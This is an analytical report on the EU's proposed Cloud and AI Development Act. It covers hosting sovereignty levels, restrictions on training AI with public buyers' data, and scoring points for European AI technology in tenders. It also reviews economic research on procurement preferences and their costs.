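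Annex III, the list of evidence for auditors, adds another uncertainty because an auditor might read it as requiring the model to be built in Europe. It mentions records showing that "build, test and release locations are in the EU", as well as documents on a model's training sources. However, the list shouldn't create a new condition on a model's origin, because the evidence concerns how the provider uses customer data and the Commission calls the list indicative.

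### Training AI on a buyer's data

From level 2 upward, nobody may use data generated by the service to train or fine-tune an AI system operated by a foreign state or a company established outside the EU. For example, if a hospital uses an AI assistant at this level to write discharge letters, OpenAI's American company may not train its models on the resulting data.

This criterion treats AI operators differently depending on where they are established, but it affects only what happens after a buyer starts using a service. An American model can still reach level 2. Mistral could use the same records if the contract and the GDPR allowed it. That would give it training data its American rivals can't have.

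Irion and Warso point out two gaps in the ban. It covers data generated by using the service but doesn't explicitly cover all customer data, such as files that a hospital uploads. It also doesn't expressly stop a provider from training its own AI on the data inside the EU. American groups may also benefit from the second gap, because an Irish subsidiary is a company established in the EU. Irion and Warso want to ban any training on a public body's data without the body's explicit permission.

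The Commission's list of evidence goes further than the criterion. Under that list, auditors should look for contract clauses that cover customer-derived data and allow processing only to deliver the service, not to improve models. If the Commission wants this limit, it would be safer to put it in the criterion. In the meantime, a hospital can put the same clause in its own contract.

### A hospital's choice

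A public hospital that wants an assistant to summarise patient files might be considering three offers. The first is an American model, such as Claude, on an American-owned cloud in Frankfurt. The second is a Mistral model on the same cloud. The third is Qwen on a cloud that an EU company owns and controls. The table assumes that each provider meets the ordinary requirements on staff, location and security.

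| Offer | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American model, American-owned cloud | Yes | Only with proven safeguards | No, unless the Commission recognises the US | No |
| Mistral model, American-owned cloud | Yes | Only with proven safeguards | No, unless the Commission recognises the US | No |
| Qwen, EU-controlled cloud | Yes | Yes, after software checks | Yes, after software checks | Unclear |

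The hospital must first find out whether its government has put patient records on the public order list. If not, all three offers qualify and the hospital can choose on quality and price.

At level 2, the American-owned cloud has to prove that its parent company can't obtain the files, despite the CLOUD Act, the American law on access to data held abroad. For stored files, it could let the hospital keep the encryption keys. This is harder with an AI assistant, because the model normally has to process readable text. Special processors can isolate that text from the cloud's administrators while the model works, but compliance would depend on whether the auditor trusted those processors.

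Choosing Mistral doesn't change this, because the files pass through the same machines. A US order against an American developer would not affect a French model, but an order against the cloud company would interrupt service for both French and American models.

At level 3, only the EU-controlled cloud running Qwen qualifies without special recognition by the Commission. Mistral's model or an American open-weight model would also qualify if the hospital ran it on that cloud. The hospital therefore needs a European-controlled cloud, but not a European-trained model, to meet the strictest level it is likely to face.

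The hospital would learn little about Qwen itself from a level 3 certificate, because the levels don't cover whether a model summarises correctly, writes good Latvian or contains a hidden trigger. The hospital would have to require tests for these in its tender.

The hospital could also avoid the levels altogether by buying servers and running a model in its own building. Article 30 wouldn't apply because the hospital would not be buying a cloud service. A small model might make this affordable. The hospital would then be responsible for security and maintenance, and no auditor would check its software under the Act.

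### Objections from industry

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, attacked the proposal on the day it appeared. Its two main objections, in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), are that the proposal is discriminatory and that it risks severely fragmenting the market.

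The charge of discrimination is fair for levels 3 and 4. Even if its encryption and contracts are better than a European rival's, an American-owned company can't reach level 4, and it can reach level 3 only if the Commission recognises the United States. The charge is weaker for level 1, which would cover most public activities, though even this level requires a European subsidiary and local data centres.

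The Commission doesn't answer the CCIA directly in the proposal, but it anticipates the complaint in several recitals, arguing that most services won't need the highest levels, that associated countries can gain access to level 3, and that the EU may restrict access where public order requires it. The last argument relies on an exception in the Government Procurement Agreement and would be easier to defend for police files than for a long list of ordinary health services. Its strength therefore depends largely on how many activities governments put on their lists.

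The objection that the Act would fragment the market is less convincing. The 27 national governments would make their own risk assessments, so the same hospital software might need level 2 in one country and level 3 in another. But France and Germany already have separate national criteria, and the Commission argues that such schemes are dividing the market. Under the Act, a provider would need only one recognition for the whole EU, and the Commission could correct unusual national assessments.

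European telecoms companies are more favourable. Connect Europe (2026), their trade association, welcomes the common criteria and asks for "ambitious but proportionate" sovereignty requirements. Its members sell cloud services and could win contracts that would otherwise go to American companies.

### Objections from Open Future and the University of Amsterdam

Irion (University of Amsterdam) and Warso think the Act would do too little. They expect it to preserve the status quo because it treats dependence on foreign clouds as a security risk to particular activities. Many town halls could each decide that using Microsoft poses no threat to public order, leaving them collectively as dependent on it as before.

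They want Parliament and the Council to remove the public order threshold or define it broadly, and to let public bodies require higher levels for other activities. They fear that level 1 will otherwise become the most that public bodies can require for those activities. The Commission describes level 1 as a minimum, and a school could accept a bid from a level 3 provider. But if the school required level 3, an American bidder could argue that the school had no public order reason to exclude it. An explicit right to require higher levels would remove that doubt.

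Irion and Warso also object that level 2 leaves room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the large American companies. It does, and the Commission seems to have intended this, since level 2 has detailed safeguards for foreign-controlled providers. Whether this is a weakness depends on how auditors apply those safeguards. If they accept contractual promises, level 2 will add little to what American companies already advertise. If they require proof that a parent company can't switch off the service, few American-owned clouds may pass.

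Irion and Warso worry about the exception for associated countries because the Commission could recognise a country under diplomatic pressure. They propose a public consultation and a published assessment of each condition. These steps would cost little and make it harder to recognise the United States without explaining the June order. They also propose giving the EU-wide supervision to an independent board of national authorities instead of the Commission.

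Their proposal to include critical hardware is harder to carry out, because no provider can currently run a large model on European processors alone. The Commission leaves chips to other legislation, including its revisions of the Chips Act and the Cybersecurity Act. Requiring providers to document their chip suppliers and plan for a shortage would be more realistic.

The two researchers would also make using several cloud providers the default, whereas the Commission only asks governments to consider it. They would turn the duty to encourage open source into an "open source first" rule, which for AI could help Chinese developers as much as European ones.

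### Progress through Parliament and the Council

Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, recommended a cloud and AI act in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. The European Commission held a public consultation between April and July 2025 and received 436 responses. Parliament adopted a resolution on 22 January 2026. The Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026) describes it as a "strong call" for more technological sovereignty. On 8 May, less than four weeks before the Commission published the proposal, its internal review board approved the impact assessment but asked for further improvements.

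Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, now have an equal say in the proposal, according to Parliament's summary of the procedure. Parliament's draft report would extend mandatory sovereignty requirements to private operators of critical services, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*. Under the Commission's version, these companies may assess their own risks, and the Commission could require them to do so only in specific circumstances.

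The change could bring private hospitals, banks and energy companies under the rules and create a much larger market for European clouds. Connect Europe, whose members run telecoms networks, urges caution. Those members could face the new requirements as buyers and benefit from them as sellers. Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported on 11 November that members of Parliament want the Act to increase European control over essential technologies and help European companies grow.

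The Irish presidency of the Council planned to make progress on the Act between July and December 2026, according to CENTR's *EU policy update June 2026* (2026). The Council did not list the Act among the main debates for its 3 December meeting of internal market and industry ministers.

After adoption, the Commission would review the criteria in Annex II at least every 18 months and could amend them unless Parliament or the Council objected. A hospital's five-year contract could span three reviews, so the hospital should require its provider to keep the necessary level or help it move to another provider.

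## Points for European technology in the proposed Act

Article 32 of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would require public buyers to reward the use of European AI models. The Act's hosting levels, however, do not cover models. In recital 10 of its proposal, the European Commission counts remote access to an AI system as a cloud service but excludes "the AI system itself and its underlying model". A ministry that uses GPT-6 through an API would therefore probably need a recognised supplier, but the model's origin would not matter for the hosting levels.

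Article 32 would make the model relevant again by giving points to bids that use European technology, which the Commission calls "Union added value". The Commission wants these points to play a minor part, but under its suggested weighting they could offset a price 50% higher.

### What buyers would score

In tenders for "innovative cloud computing services and AI systems", contracting authorities would have to evaluate each bidder's contribution to a European cloud and AI ecosystem. Article 32(3) lists four factors they would consider. The examples in the table are invented.

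| Point | What the buyer evaluates | What might earn points |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | How far the bidder strengthens the EU's digital supply chain, for instance with software or hardware designed or made there | A cloud that runs on its German owner's own software |
| (b) | How far the bidder has integrated technology developed in the EU, including results of EU-funded research, and uses standards, software, models or other tools developed there | An assistant built on EuroLLM |
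| (c) | How far the innovation behind the service strengthens security of supply and the European ecosystem | A new way to keep an assistant running after its developer withdraws |
| (d) | How far the service runs on computing, storage and network hardware designed or made in the EU | Network equipment made in Finland |

Models appear only in point (b), in a list with standards and software. If a buyer split 15 points equally, point (b) would be worth 3.75, and the model would account for only part of that. But the Commission doesn't prescribe a split, so a ministry that cares mostly about the model could put 10 points on (b) and divide the rest among the others.

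Few bidders for an AI service could earn much under point (d), since nobody can yet run a large model on European processors alone. Where European hardware isn't feasible, the buyer may reward components from "a third country that contributes" to security of supply. A bidder could argue that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI processors, is such a country. If buyers accepted that, nearly every bid would earn the same points under (d).

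A bidder doesn't have to be European to earn points under (b). EuroLLM's licence lets anyone use the model commercially, so an American cloud company could build an assistant on it and claim credit for using EU-funded research. It could do the same with a Mistral model, and Mistral would earn licence fees if the company won the contract. Point (b) therefore helps European developers more reliably than it helps European cloud companies.

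Under Article 32(2), buyers could reward far less than the phrase "contribution to the development of a European cloud and AI ecosystem" suggests. The article repeats the existing rules that criteria must relate to the contract and appear in the tender documents, and it does not allow buyers unrestricted freedom of choice. Amazon would get no points for its planned data centres in Brandenburg in a tender for a service that runs elsewhere, and Mistral would get none for its research jobs in Paris if its bid used another company's model.

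### Which purchases count as innovative

The Commission doesn't define "innovative" in the proposal. The 2014 procurement directive describes innovation as putting into practice a new or significantly improved product, service or process, but the Commission borrows only the directive's definition of a contracting authority.

It is also unclear whether "innovative" applies to AI systems. "Innovative cloud computing services and AI systems" could mean that both must be innovative, or that the article covers every AI system but only innovative cloud services. In recital 67, which explains the article, the Commission drops the word and refers to "cloud computing services and AI systems". That favours the wider reading, though a court would give more weight to the article.

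Article 32 probably does not cover a city's renewal of its email hosting on any reading, but it probably does cover a ministry's purchase of its first AI assistant for summarising case files. It is less clear whether the article covers a city's standard subscription to a chatbot that thousands of organisations already use. The city could call the chatbot an ordinary product, while a losing European bidder could point out that the developer released the underlying model six weeks ago.

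*The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, an analysis by the Belgian law firm Eubelius, notes that the duty would apply whatever the contract is worth. That is unusual in EU procurement law, and it would bring in small contracts for remote access to a model that fall well below the 2014 directive's thresholds. However, a small purchase that national law allows without competition has no award criteria to which the points could be added. Publicly owned utilities, such as a municipal water company, would be exempt from the Act's procurement rules.

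Buyers covered by the rule could no longer choose on price alone, because the proposed Act would require every such tender to include a quality evaluation that covers the added-value criteria. The Malta Business Bureau's *CADA Brief* (2026) draws the same conclusion for Maltese authorities.

Article 32 would not cover a hospital that downloads TildeOpen for free and buys servers to run it. The download involves no tender, and the servers are hardware, which is neither a cloud service nor an AI system. The hospital would therefore have no duty to consider where the model came from, even though buyers that run a model themselves have the most control over it.

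### Whether a fine-tuned model is "developed in the Union"

A firm in Lyon could fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen on French administrative documents and offer the result to a ministry. Whether the firm would earn points for a European model depends on what "developed" means, and the Commission leaves that term undefined too.

Other parts of the proposal count against the firm. Article 5 would have the Commission's planned AI support centres accelerate "the development and fine-tuning of AI models", which suggests that the Commission regards development and fine-tuning as separate activities. The purpose of Article 32 also counts against the firm, because the ministry would still depend on Alibaba for a successor to Qwen.

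Point (b) also covers "other technology developed in the Union", so the firm could reasonably claim points for the training data, tuning method and adjusted weights it developed in Lyon, even if it got none for the base model.

Since buyers would score "the extent to which" a bidder uses European technology, they could give partial marks. A ministry that allots 5 points to the model might give all 5 for a base model trained from scratch by a team in the EU, and 1 for fine-tuning a foreign one. For cases in between, it could borrow the one-third limit that the AI Act guidelines set for modified models. A ministry that publishes such a scale beforehand would be much safer in court than one that decides after opening the bids.

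"In the Union" refers to a place, and point (b) has no ownership test. A model that Google's researchers developed in Paris would qualify under this wording, while the Swiss model Apertus would not. Mistral's Large 4 should qualify however a buyer reads the phrase, because a French company trained it in European data centres. If Mistral trained its next model in Texas, the buyer would have to decide whether development happens where the engineers work or where the computers are.

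### What 15 points can offset

In recital 67, the Commission says buyers "could consider a maximum weighting of 15 out of 120 points", or 12.5%. The figure is only a suggested ceiling, although Agence Europe reported that the criterion would account for 15 points. Article 32 contains no number, so a buyer could give the criterion a single point, or try 20 and defend the choice.

Take a tender with 60 points for quality, 45 for price and 15 for added value. The buyer works out the price score with a common formula:

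Price score = 45 × lowest price ÷ bid price

Suppose two bids are equal in quality, but the more expensive one leads by all 15 added-value points. The cheaper bid gets the full 45 points for price. The more expensive bid ties if it gets 30 points for price, which happens when its price is 1.5 times the lowest. A 15-point lead therefore offsets a price 50% higher. In general, the price difference that a lead can offset, as a share of the lower price, is the lead divided by the difference between 45 and the lead. A 12-point lead offsets a price 12 ÷ 33, or about 36%, higher.

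The same lead in points matters more when price has less weight. Each column below adds up to 120 points, counting the 15 for added value.

| Lead in added value | Price 75, quality 30 | Price 45, quality 60 | Price 30, quality 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 12 points | 19% | 36% | 67% |
| 15 points | 25% | 50% | 100% |

If a ministry gives price only 30 points, perhaps because it wants the most capable model, a European bidder with the full 15-point lead could charge twice as much as an equally good rival and still match its total score. The effect also depends on the price formula. If the ministry in the middle column deducted 1% of the price points for every 1% above the lowest price, the same lead would offset a price difference of 33% instead of 50%.

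The points can also offset weaker performance. If quality is worth 60 points, a 15-point lead makes up for losing a quarter of the quality points when prices are equal. Large 4 trails the best American models by a wide margin on general tests, but the gap might be much smaller for a ministry that needs only summaries.

In practice, the criterion could count for more than 12.5%. Bidders that pass strict minimum requirements often get similar quality marks, say between 48 and 54 out of 60. Their added-value marks could range from 0 to 15. Added value would then separate the bids more than quality would, although quality officially counts four times as much.

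An example with invented marks shows how this could work in a close contest. An American company bids €1 million for the ministry's assistant, and the firm from Lyon bids €1.15 million with its fine-tuned Qwen.

| | American model | Fine-tuned Qwen, counted as European | Fine-tuned Qwen, not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (60) | 52 | 48 | 48 |
| Price (45) | 45 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| Added value (15) | 3 | 14 | 9 |
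| **Total** | **100** | **101.1** | **96.1** |

The American company would win by almost 10 points without the added-value criterion, but with it the winner depends on whether the ministry gives the French firm 5 points for a model that Alibaba trained.

### A criterion that must not be decisive

Under Article 32(2)(d), the added-value criteria must be "ancillary and not decisive in the award of the contract". Eubelius points out that this wording is a problem because a buyer can't know in advance how close the bids will be on price and quality, so even a small weighting can decide the result. It does so whenever one bidder's lead in added value is larger than its rival's combined lead on everything else.

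If "not decisive" means that the added-value points may not change the result of any individual tender, the award in the example is unlawful. The American company could show this simply by removing the added-value column from the ministry's marks, because it would then have won.

That reading can't be right, because buyers would have to score European technology and then ignore the score whenever it would change the winner, leaving Article 32 with no effect on any award. A court would more likely take "decisive" to refer to the criterion's weight, which must stay well below that of price and quality. Recital 67 supports this, since the Commission wants the criterion to remain "proportionate and subordinate" to the main ones. But nobody can be sure before a court rules, and bidders who narrowly lose early tenders would have reason to challenge the result.

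A buyer can reduce the risk by testing its scoring on invented bids before it publishes the tender, and by lowering the weighting for added value if it changes the winner too often. The buyer should not use added value as a tie-breaker between equal bids, because it would then decide who wins.

European bidders could also sue. If a city left the criterion out because it decided that its new assistant wasn't innovative, a losing bidder with a European model could argue that the city had broken a mandatory rule.

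American companies could also object under the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement. The agreement prohibits "offsets", which it defines as conditions that encourage local development, such as the use of domestic content. Points for European hardware and software closely resemble offsets. The agreement's exception for public order would be hard to invoke, because Article 32 would apply even to systems unrelated to public order, such as an assistant that answers questions about library opening hours. EU courts rarely let companies rely directly on WTO rules to set aside EU legislation, so a complaint by the US government is the more likely challenge.

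The preferences allowed under the Commission's general procurement reform of September 2026 would treat suppliers covered by trade agreements the same as European suppliers. If the reform and the Act both passed as proposed, a court might have to decide whether "developed in the Union" can exclude an American model.

In Brussels Signal's *Protectionist EU cloud rules will curb US Big Tech firms access* (2026), Dirk Auer of the International Center for Law & Economics, responding to a leaked draft, objects that governments could award contracts to domestic firms even when a foreign competitor is cheaper or more capable. The calculations above show that this can happen, within limits. He also says the draft mandates European software and hardware. The published Article 32 doesn't require them, since a bid with no European technology can still win if it leads by enough on quality and price.

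### Other measures that could help European developers

Four further measures in the proposal could bring European developers customers or computing time.

| Measure | What is binding | Does it depend on European origin? |
|---|---|---|
| Added-value points (Article 32) | Buyers must include the criteria but choose the weighting | Yes, for the technology |
| 25% of purchases from innovative small firms (Article 33) | Governments must report, plan and pursue the aim, but need not reach it | No |
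| Central purchasing by the Commission (Article 37) | Nothing: the Commission may offer it and buyers may join | No |
| Open source (Article 41) | The EU and governments must encourage it, but buyers need not choose it | No |
| Computing time for frontier AI projects (Articles 8 and 9) | The EU and governments must provide it if they have capacity | Partly: at least three member states must take part |

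**Small firms.** Member states would have to "pursue as objective" that at least 25% of their cloud and AI procurement goes to innovative small and medium-sized enterprises. Recital 68 has a narrower aim of 25% of "innovation procedures" and doesn't require the firms to be innovative. The Commission doesn't specify whether the share refers to the value or the number of contracts. If one cloud contract takes €80 million of the €100 million a government spends, the government can reach 25% by value only by giving that contract to a small firm, but it could reach 25% by number with a few small contracts.

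Mistral would not count towards the target, because the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise requires fewer than 250 staff and Mistral's science team alone has about 300. Tilde, which won an EU contest reserved for such firms, is a more likely beneficiary. But a ten-person Belgian company that resells access to Claude would count too, because the target does not depend on where the firm or its model comes from. Only a softer duty to promote "matchmaking" between public buyers and suppliers refers to European firms.

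**Central purchasing.** The Commission could buy cloud services, software and AI systems on behalf of national and local authorities, or buy and resell them. It would first need an agreement with at least two member states. A city could join even if its national government had not, and would pay a fee. This may be the proposal's most useful measure for a small town with no one who can evaluate an AI model. A developer such as Mistral could reach hundreds of buyers through one competition instead of bidding to each separately.

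Eubelius doubts whether the Commission can write one specification that suits such varied projects. Large contracts also tend to favour large suppliers, which conflicts with the aim of helping small firms unless the Commission divides the contracts into lots.

Central purchasing may even let public buyers avoid Article 32, which applies to "contracting authorities", a term that doesn't cover EU institutions. The Commission explicitly added those institutions to Article 30, on hosting, but not to Article 32. Under Article 39, a city that buys through the Commission counts as having met its own procurement obligations. If the Commission left out the added-value criteria, the city could apparently buy an American model without anyone scoring its origin. The draft doesn't prevent this, though the Commission would be unlikely to do it, having included sovereignty in its own €180 million cloud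 tender.

**Open source.** Article 41 is headed "open source first", but it would only require the EU and governments to encourage public bodies to use open standards and open-source components, taking account of security, cost and other objective factors. Recital 84 mentions an obligation "to conduct an open-source assessment", but no article contains one. The mention may be left over from an earlier draft.

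This measure could work against the leading European model, Mistral's Large 4. The proposal takes its definition of an open-source licence from a 2024 regulation, under which a licence must permit all uses. Large 4's limits on resale therefore probably disqualify it, while Qwen 3 32B, EuroLLM and Mistral's Small 4 qualify because they have Apache licences.

**Computing time.** Articles 8 and 9 are the only measures here that directly support training models. The Commission could recognise a project as a "frontier AI priority project" if the project aimed to develop the next generation of frontier models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, which is one of the goals in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). At least three member states would have to take part and pool computing time. A consortium of states or another body eligible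 for EU funding could run the project, so Mistral might qualify if three governments backed it.

The EU would then have to match at least the computing time that the governments contribute. If three countries each gave 1 million processor-hours, the EU would add 3 million, for a total of 6 million. That would cover about one training run the size of Large 4's, but not the failed experiments that come before it.

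The duty to match applies only as far as the EU has spare time on its share of the European supercomputers, and existing projects keep the time they already have. Unlike in its Frontier AI Grand Challenge, the Commission does not require the developer to release the weights. For industrial and public-sector AI, the EU and governments need only "endeavour" to provide enough computing time.

A model trained this way would have an advantage in later tenders, because point (b) of Article 32 rewards the results of EU-funded research. The EU would then be supporting the same model twice, with computing time and tender points.

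### Criticism from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the one for this Act twice before approving it. The Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) collects all three opinions.

In its first opinion, the Board asked for clear definitions of "sovereign solutions" and "EU-made", and called the benefit-cost ratios "not plausible". In its second, it found the main measures still too vague to assess and said the benefits appeared overestimated. The Board thought the results depended heavily on assumptions the Commission had admitted were arbitrary, including the growth in European companies' market share and the extra cost of sovereign services. A second rejection is normally final, unless the Commission's political leadership lets the proposal continue.

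The Board's third opinion was positive, but the Board still wanted the Commission to explain how public buyers would use and assess the non-price criteria. The Commission then published the proposal without defining "innovative" or "developed", so buyers still don't have a full explanation.

The Board also asked why the Commission's test was whether technology came from "outside of the country of dependencies", rather than from within the EU, and why it had set the dependency threshold at 50%. The impact assessment therefore seems to have analysed a different preference from the one in Article 32, which rewards technology from the EU and has no such threshold. If the aim were to reduce dependence on the United States, Apertus would serve it as well as EuroLLM, and a Chinese model might count too. Under Article 32, only EuroLLM of these would earn points for its origin.

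The Board's criticism means that the Commission proposed the added-value criteria without a convincing estimate of what they would cost buyers or how much they would benefit European developers. It doesn't prove that the policy would fail, because the Board judges the quality of the Commission's analysis.

### Pressure for a stronger preference

Members of the European Parliament have wanted to go much further than Article 32's 15 points, which must not be decisive. According to heise online's *Digital liberation*, the resolution they adopted in early 2026 would let member states favour European technology providers in strategic sectors.

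European developers might gain more from two amendments to Article 32 than from a higher weighting, which would strengthen the case of any losing bidder who argues that the criterion was decisive. One amendment would define "developed in the Union", and the other would state that "not decisive" refers to the weighting. Cautious buyers could then use all 15 points without expecting a lawsuit.

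## What studies of purchasing preferences have found

Article 32 is still a proposal, so nobody can measure its effects yet. But economists have studied the preferences that governments have long given small firms and domestic manufacturers in tenders. The modest preferences they studied either changed few winners or raised prices little. Large preferences can cost much more, mainly because strong bidders stop competing.

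### How a preference changes an award

Suppose a city buys an AI assistant on price alone and gives European suppliers a 5% preference. When it ranks the offers, it subtracts 5% of the lowest foreign bid from each European bid, but it pays the winner its full bid. If an American company bids €1 million and a European one €1.04 million, the European bid counts as €990,000 and wins. The preference costs the city €40,000. California uses the same rule to help small firms win road contracts.

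This calculation assumes that the companies ignore the preference when they set their prices. If the American company expects the preference and bids €980,000, the European bid counts as €991,000 and loses, and the city pays €20,000 less than it would have without a preference. The European company could also raise its bid to €1.049 million and still beat an American bid of €1 million.

A preference also affects which companies bid, because preparing a bid costs money. Krasnokutskaya and Seim (2011), in *Bid Preference Programs and Participation in Highway Procurement Auctions*, estimate that this cost averaged between 2.2% and 3.9% of a Californian road project's expected price. A preference gives favoured firms more reason to bid and their rivals less reason. If the American company stays away and nobody else bids, the European company can charge far more than €1.04 million.

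### What a good test needs

Measuring the effect of a preference requires a comparison group of similar purchases without one, because prices might have changed even without the new rule. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) uses an unusually good comparison group from Russia. The government published a new list of favoured goods each year from 2011 to 2014, usually in May or June. This let the researchers compare listed goods with unlisted ones before and after each list appeared.

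Researchers also need data on losing bids to tell whether a preference affected who won. A French company may have won a contract because of a preference, or because it was the only bidder. The EU's database of public contracts, Tenders Electronic Daily, records how many companies bid but names only the winner.

The origin of the product matters as much as the seller's address, but a firm in Lyon that sells Alibaba's Qwen would appear in the database as a French supplier. Even good American data have this weakness. In *The Increasing Cost of Buying American*, Bombardini, Gonzalez-Lira and colleagues (2024) count a federal purchase as an import when the seller is abroad, so a foreign machine that an American dealer sells to the government counts as domestic.

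Finally, a lower price could reflect a worse product rather than a saving. To address this, Best and his co-authors studied standard goods, such as medicines and boots. They used contract text to sort purchases into narrow groups, and tracked delays and cost overruns as well as prices.

### Who won and what it cost

California gives its 5% preference to firms with fewer than 100 employees and average yearly receipts of at most $10 million. Krasnokutskaya and Seim studied 697 state-funded road projects from 2002 to 2005. Firms had to buy the detailed plans before they could bid, and the state published the list of buyers, so the researchers could see which firms had considered a project but not bid. They used the bids to estimate costs for firms that qualified for the preference and firms that didn't, then simulated the same auctions with other preferences or none.

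The preference changed the winner in only 5% of projects, or about 35. In the rest, the same company would have won without it, although firms and officials still had to do the paperwork and the preference may have influenced the winner's price. The state's total cost stayed within 1.5% of what it would have been without the preference. On typical projects, the preference moved 5% to 12% of profits from large firms to small ones. Small firms won 39% of the contracts but only about 15% of the money, well short of the state's 25% target.

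In *Are bid preferences benign?*, Marion (2007) studied California's road auctions. Marion explains that a preference should reduce economic efficiency but could raise or lower the government's own costs, depending on how favoured firms and their competitors respond. Krasnokutskaya and Seim list the article among the studies that found preferences costly to the government.

Their main contribution is to show how much depends on which firms choose to bid. For three of the project types they simulated, the table compares the preference that would let small firms win a quarter of the work with the one an official would choose if they assumed that the same firms always bid.

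| Type of project | Preference needed | Resulting rise in cost | Preference chosen if entry is ignored | Resulting rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized urban road repair | 20% | 3.2% | 50% | 7.8% |
| Large urban projects other than road repair | 45% | 2.4% | 75% | 13.2% |
| Medium-sized rural road repair | 10% | 1.1% | 50% | 8.3% |

For the first type, the official would expect the 50% preference to raise costs by only 0.2%, overlooking that large firms, which do this work more cheaply, would often stop bidding. On two other types of project, small firms would win a quarter of the work without any preference. Across all the projects, a preference of about 15% would meet the state's target and raise costs by 1.4%.

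The results for these larger preferences come from simulations, so they depend on a model of how firms behave. The Russian study measured the effects of a real 15% preference. When a bidder won with foreign-made goods, the government paid only 85% of its bid. Much of the data doesn't show where products were made, but the medicine data does. Among drugs made both in Russia and abroad, the preference made the government 14% more likely to buy the Russian product.

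Prices in the full sample did not change on average, partly because the government automatically saved 15% whenever a foreign product won at an unchanged bid. A buyer using Article 32 would pay every winner in full, so the Russian average probably understates what European points would cost.

The results also varied with how effective the official in charge was. Prices fell by 12% among the least effective quarter of officials but by only 0.7% among the most effective quarter, some of whom paid more than before. Best and his colleagues attribute this to competition. Less effective officials attract few bidders, and a preference encourages domestic firms to enter. The most effective officials already have plenty of bidders, so the preference mostly drives away foreign ones.

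### What Buy American rules cost

The Buy American Act of 1933 is closer in purpose to Article 32, because it favours domestic products rather than small firms. It generally requires US federal agencies to buy goods made in the United States. For most manufactured goods, domestic parts also had to make up more than half the cost of all parts, and the required share is rising to 75% by 2029. Agencies may buy foreign goods if domestic ones are unavailable or unreasonably expensive, or if a trade agreement protects the foreign supplier.

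Bombardini and her co-authors used records of every federal contract since 2001. In 2014, sellers located abroad supplied 2.8% of the manufactured goods the government bought, while imports made up 27.6% of such goods across the economy. Foreign firms may find any government tender difficult, so the Act does not explain all of that gap. The researchers therefore looked at federal purchases for use in Europe, which the Act exempts. In their most cautious estimate, ordinary home bias accounts for about half of the barrier to foreign sellers and the Act for the rest.

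They then used a model of the economy to estimate the effect of removing the Act's restrictions on finished goods. The United States would lose 50,000 to 100,000 manufacturing jobs, each of which costs the country $111,500 to $137,700 to keep. The stricter rule on parts would add about 41,300 jobs at $154,000 to $237,800 each. The Act therefore seems to change who wins many contracts, at a high cost, but this finding comes from a calibrated model, not from comparing real tenders with and without the rule.

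The study gives little support for using purchasing preferences to build an industry that improves as it grows, a goal that supporters of European AI may care about more than jobs. The American restrictions are no tighter in industries where higher output raises productivity most. Even when the researchers rearranged the restrictions in the model to match those industries perfectly, the gain was only $3.69 per person, and 13,700 jobs were lost. However, the model covers manufacturing, and AI developers may learn more from each additional customer than aircraft makers do.

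The Act also shows how hard it is to test where software comes from. It doesn't cover services, which would probably include remote access to a model. Since 2009, standard commercial products such as Microsoft Office have been exempt from the test on parts, though they must still be made in the United States. Europe could hardly copy the test on parts for AI, because it measures parts by cost. The weights of the Chinese model Qwen are free to download, so a product built on them could count as entirely European.

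### Home bias without a formal preference

Despite the EU's ban on favouring national companies, public contracts rarely cross borders. *Border Effects in European Public Procurement* (Herz and Varela-Irimia, 2017) used 1.8 million contracts awarded between 2010 and 2014 to map purchases between 1,361 small regions. A firm in the buyer's own region was over 900 times more likely to win than a foreign firm, even after adjusting for distance, language, currency and cultural differences. For IT services, the published version (Herz and Varela-Irimia, 2020) found that a local firm was almost 250 times more likely to win than a foreign one.

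These numbers are easy to misread. They compare where winners come from, so they are also affected by foreign firms that never bid. If offers are very similar, a small disadvantage can also shift almost all the business to rivals. Suppose a 1% higher price cuts a supplier's sales, relative to its rivals', by about 40%. A disadvantage equivalent to a 12% higher price would then be enough to produce a ratio of 250. If a 1% higher price reduced relative sales by only 5%, the disadvantage would have to be equivalent to tripling the price.

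To test whether buyers' choices cause the border effect, Herz and Varela-Irimia looked at contracts with a single bid, about 22% of those for which the number of bids was known. A buyer with one bid can't choose a local firm over a foreign one, but the border effect was similar for these contracts, so much of it arises before the buyer sees any offers. Foreign firms may not bid because of the cost of dealing with another country's law and language. This would also explain why the border effect is weaker for large contracts, where a fixed cost matters less. But firms may also expect to be treated unfairly. In a European Commission survey the researchers cite, 77% of 1,011 companies called a perceived preference for local bidders a relevant barrier.

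Foreign firms that don't bid directly may still win contracts through a local subsidiary. The European Court of Auditors' *Public procurement in the EU* (2023) reports that only about 5% of contracts between 2011 and 2021 went directly to a company in another country. It also cites a Commission study covering 2016 to 2019, which found that foreign companies won about 2.4% of contracts below €200 million directly and about 20% indirectly, through local subsidiaries or joint bids with local partners. The auditors could not confirm those figures because the EU database has no common identifier linking subsidiaries to their parent companies.

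None of this research shows what a formal preference would do, because it covers a market where such preferences are mostly illegal. It suggests that rules requiring equal treatment have not led many foreign companies to bid in national tenders.

### What carries over to AI models

The findings about whether firms bid are probably the ones that best apply to AI purchasing. The European Court of Auditors found that the share of tenders with only one bidder rose from 23.5% in 2011 to 41.8% in 2021, while the average number of bidders fell from 5.7 to 3.2. When there is only one bid, points for European technology can't change the ranking. They can help only by attracting a second bidder, and they do harm if they deter one.

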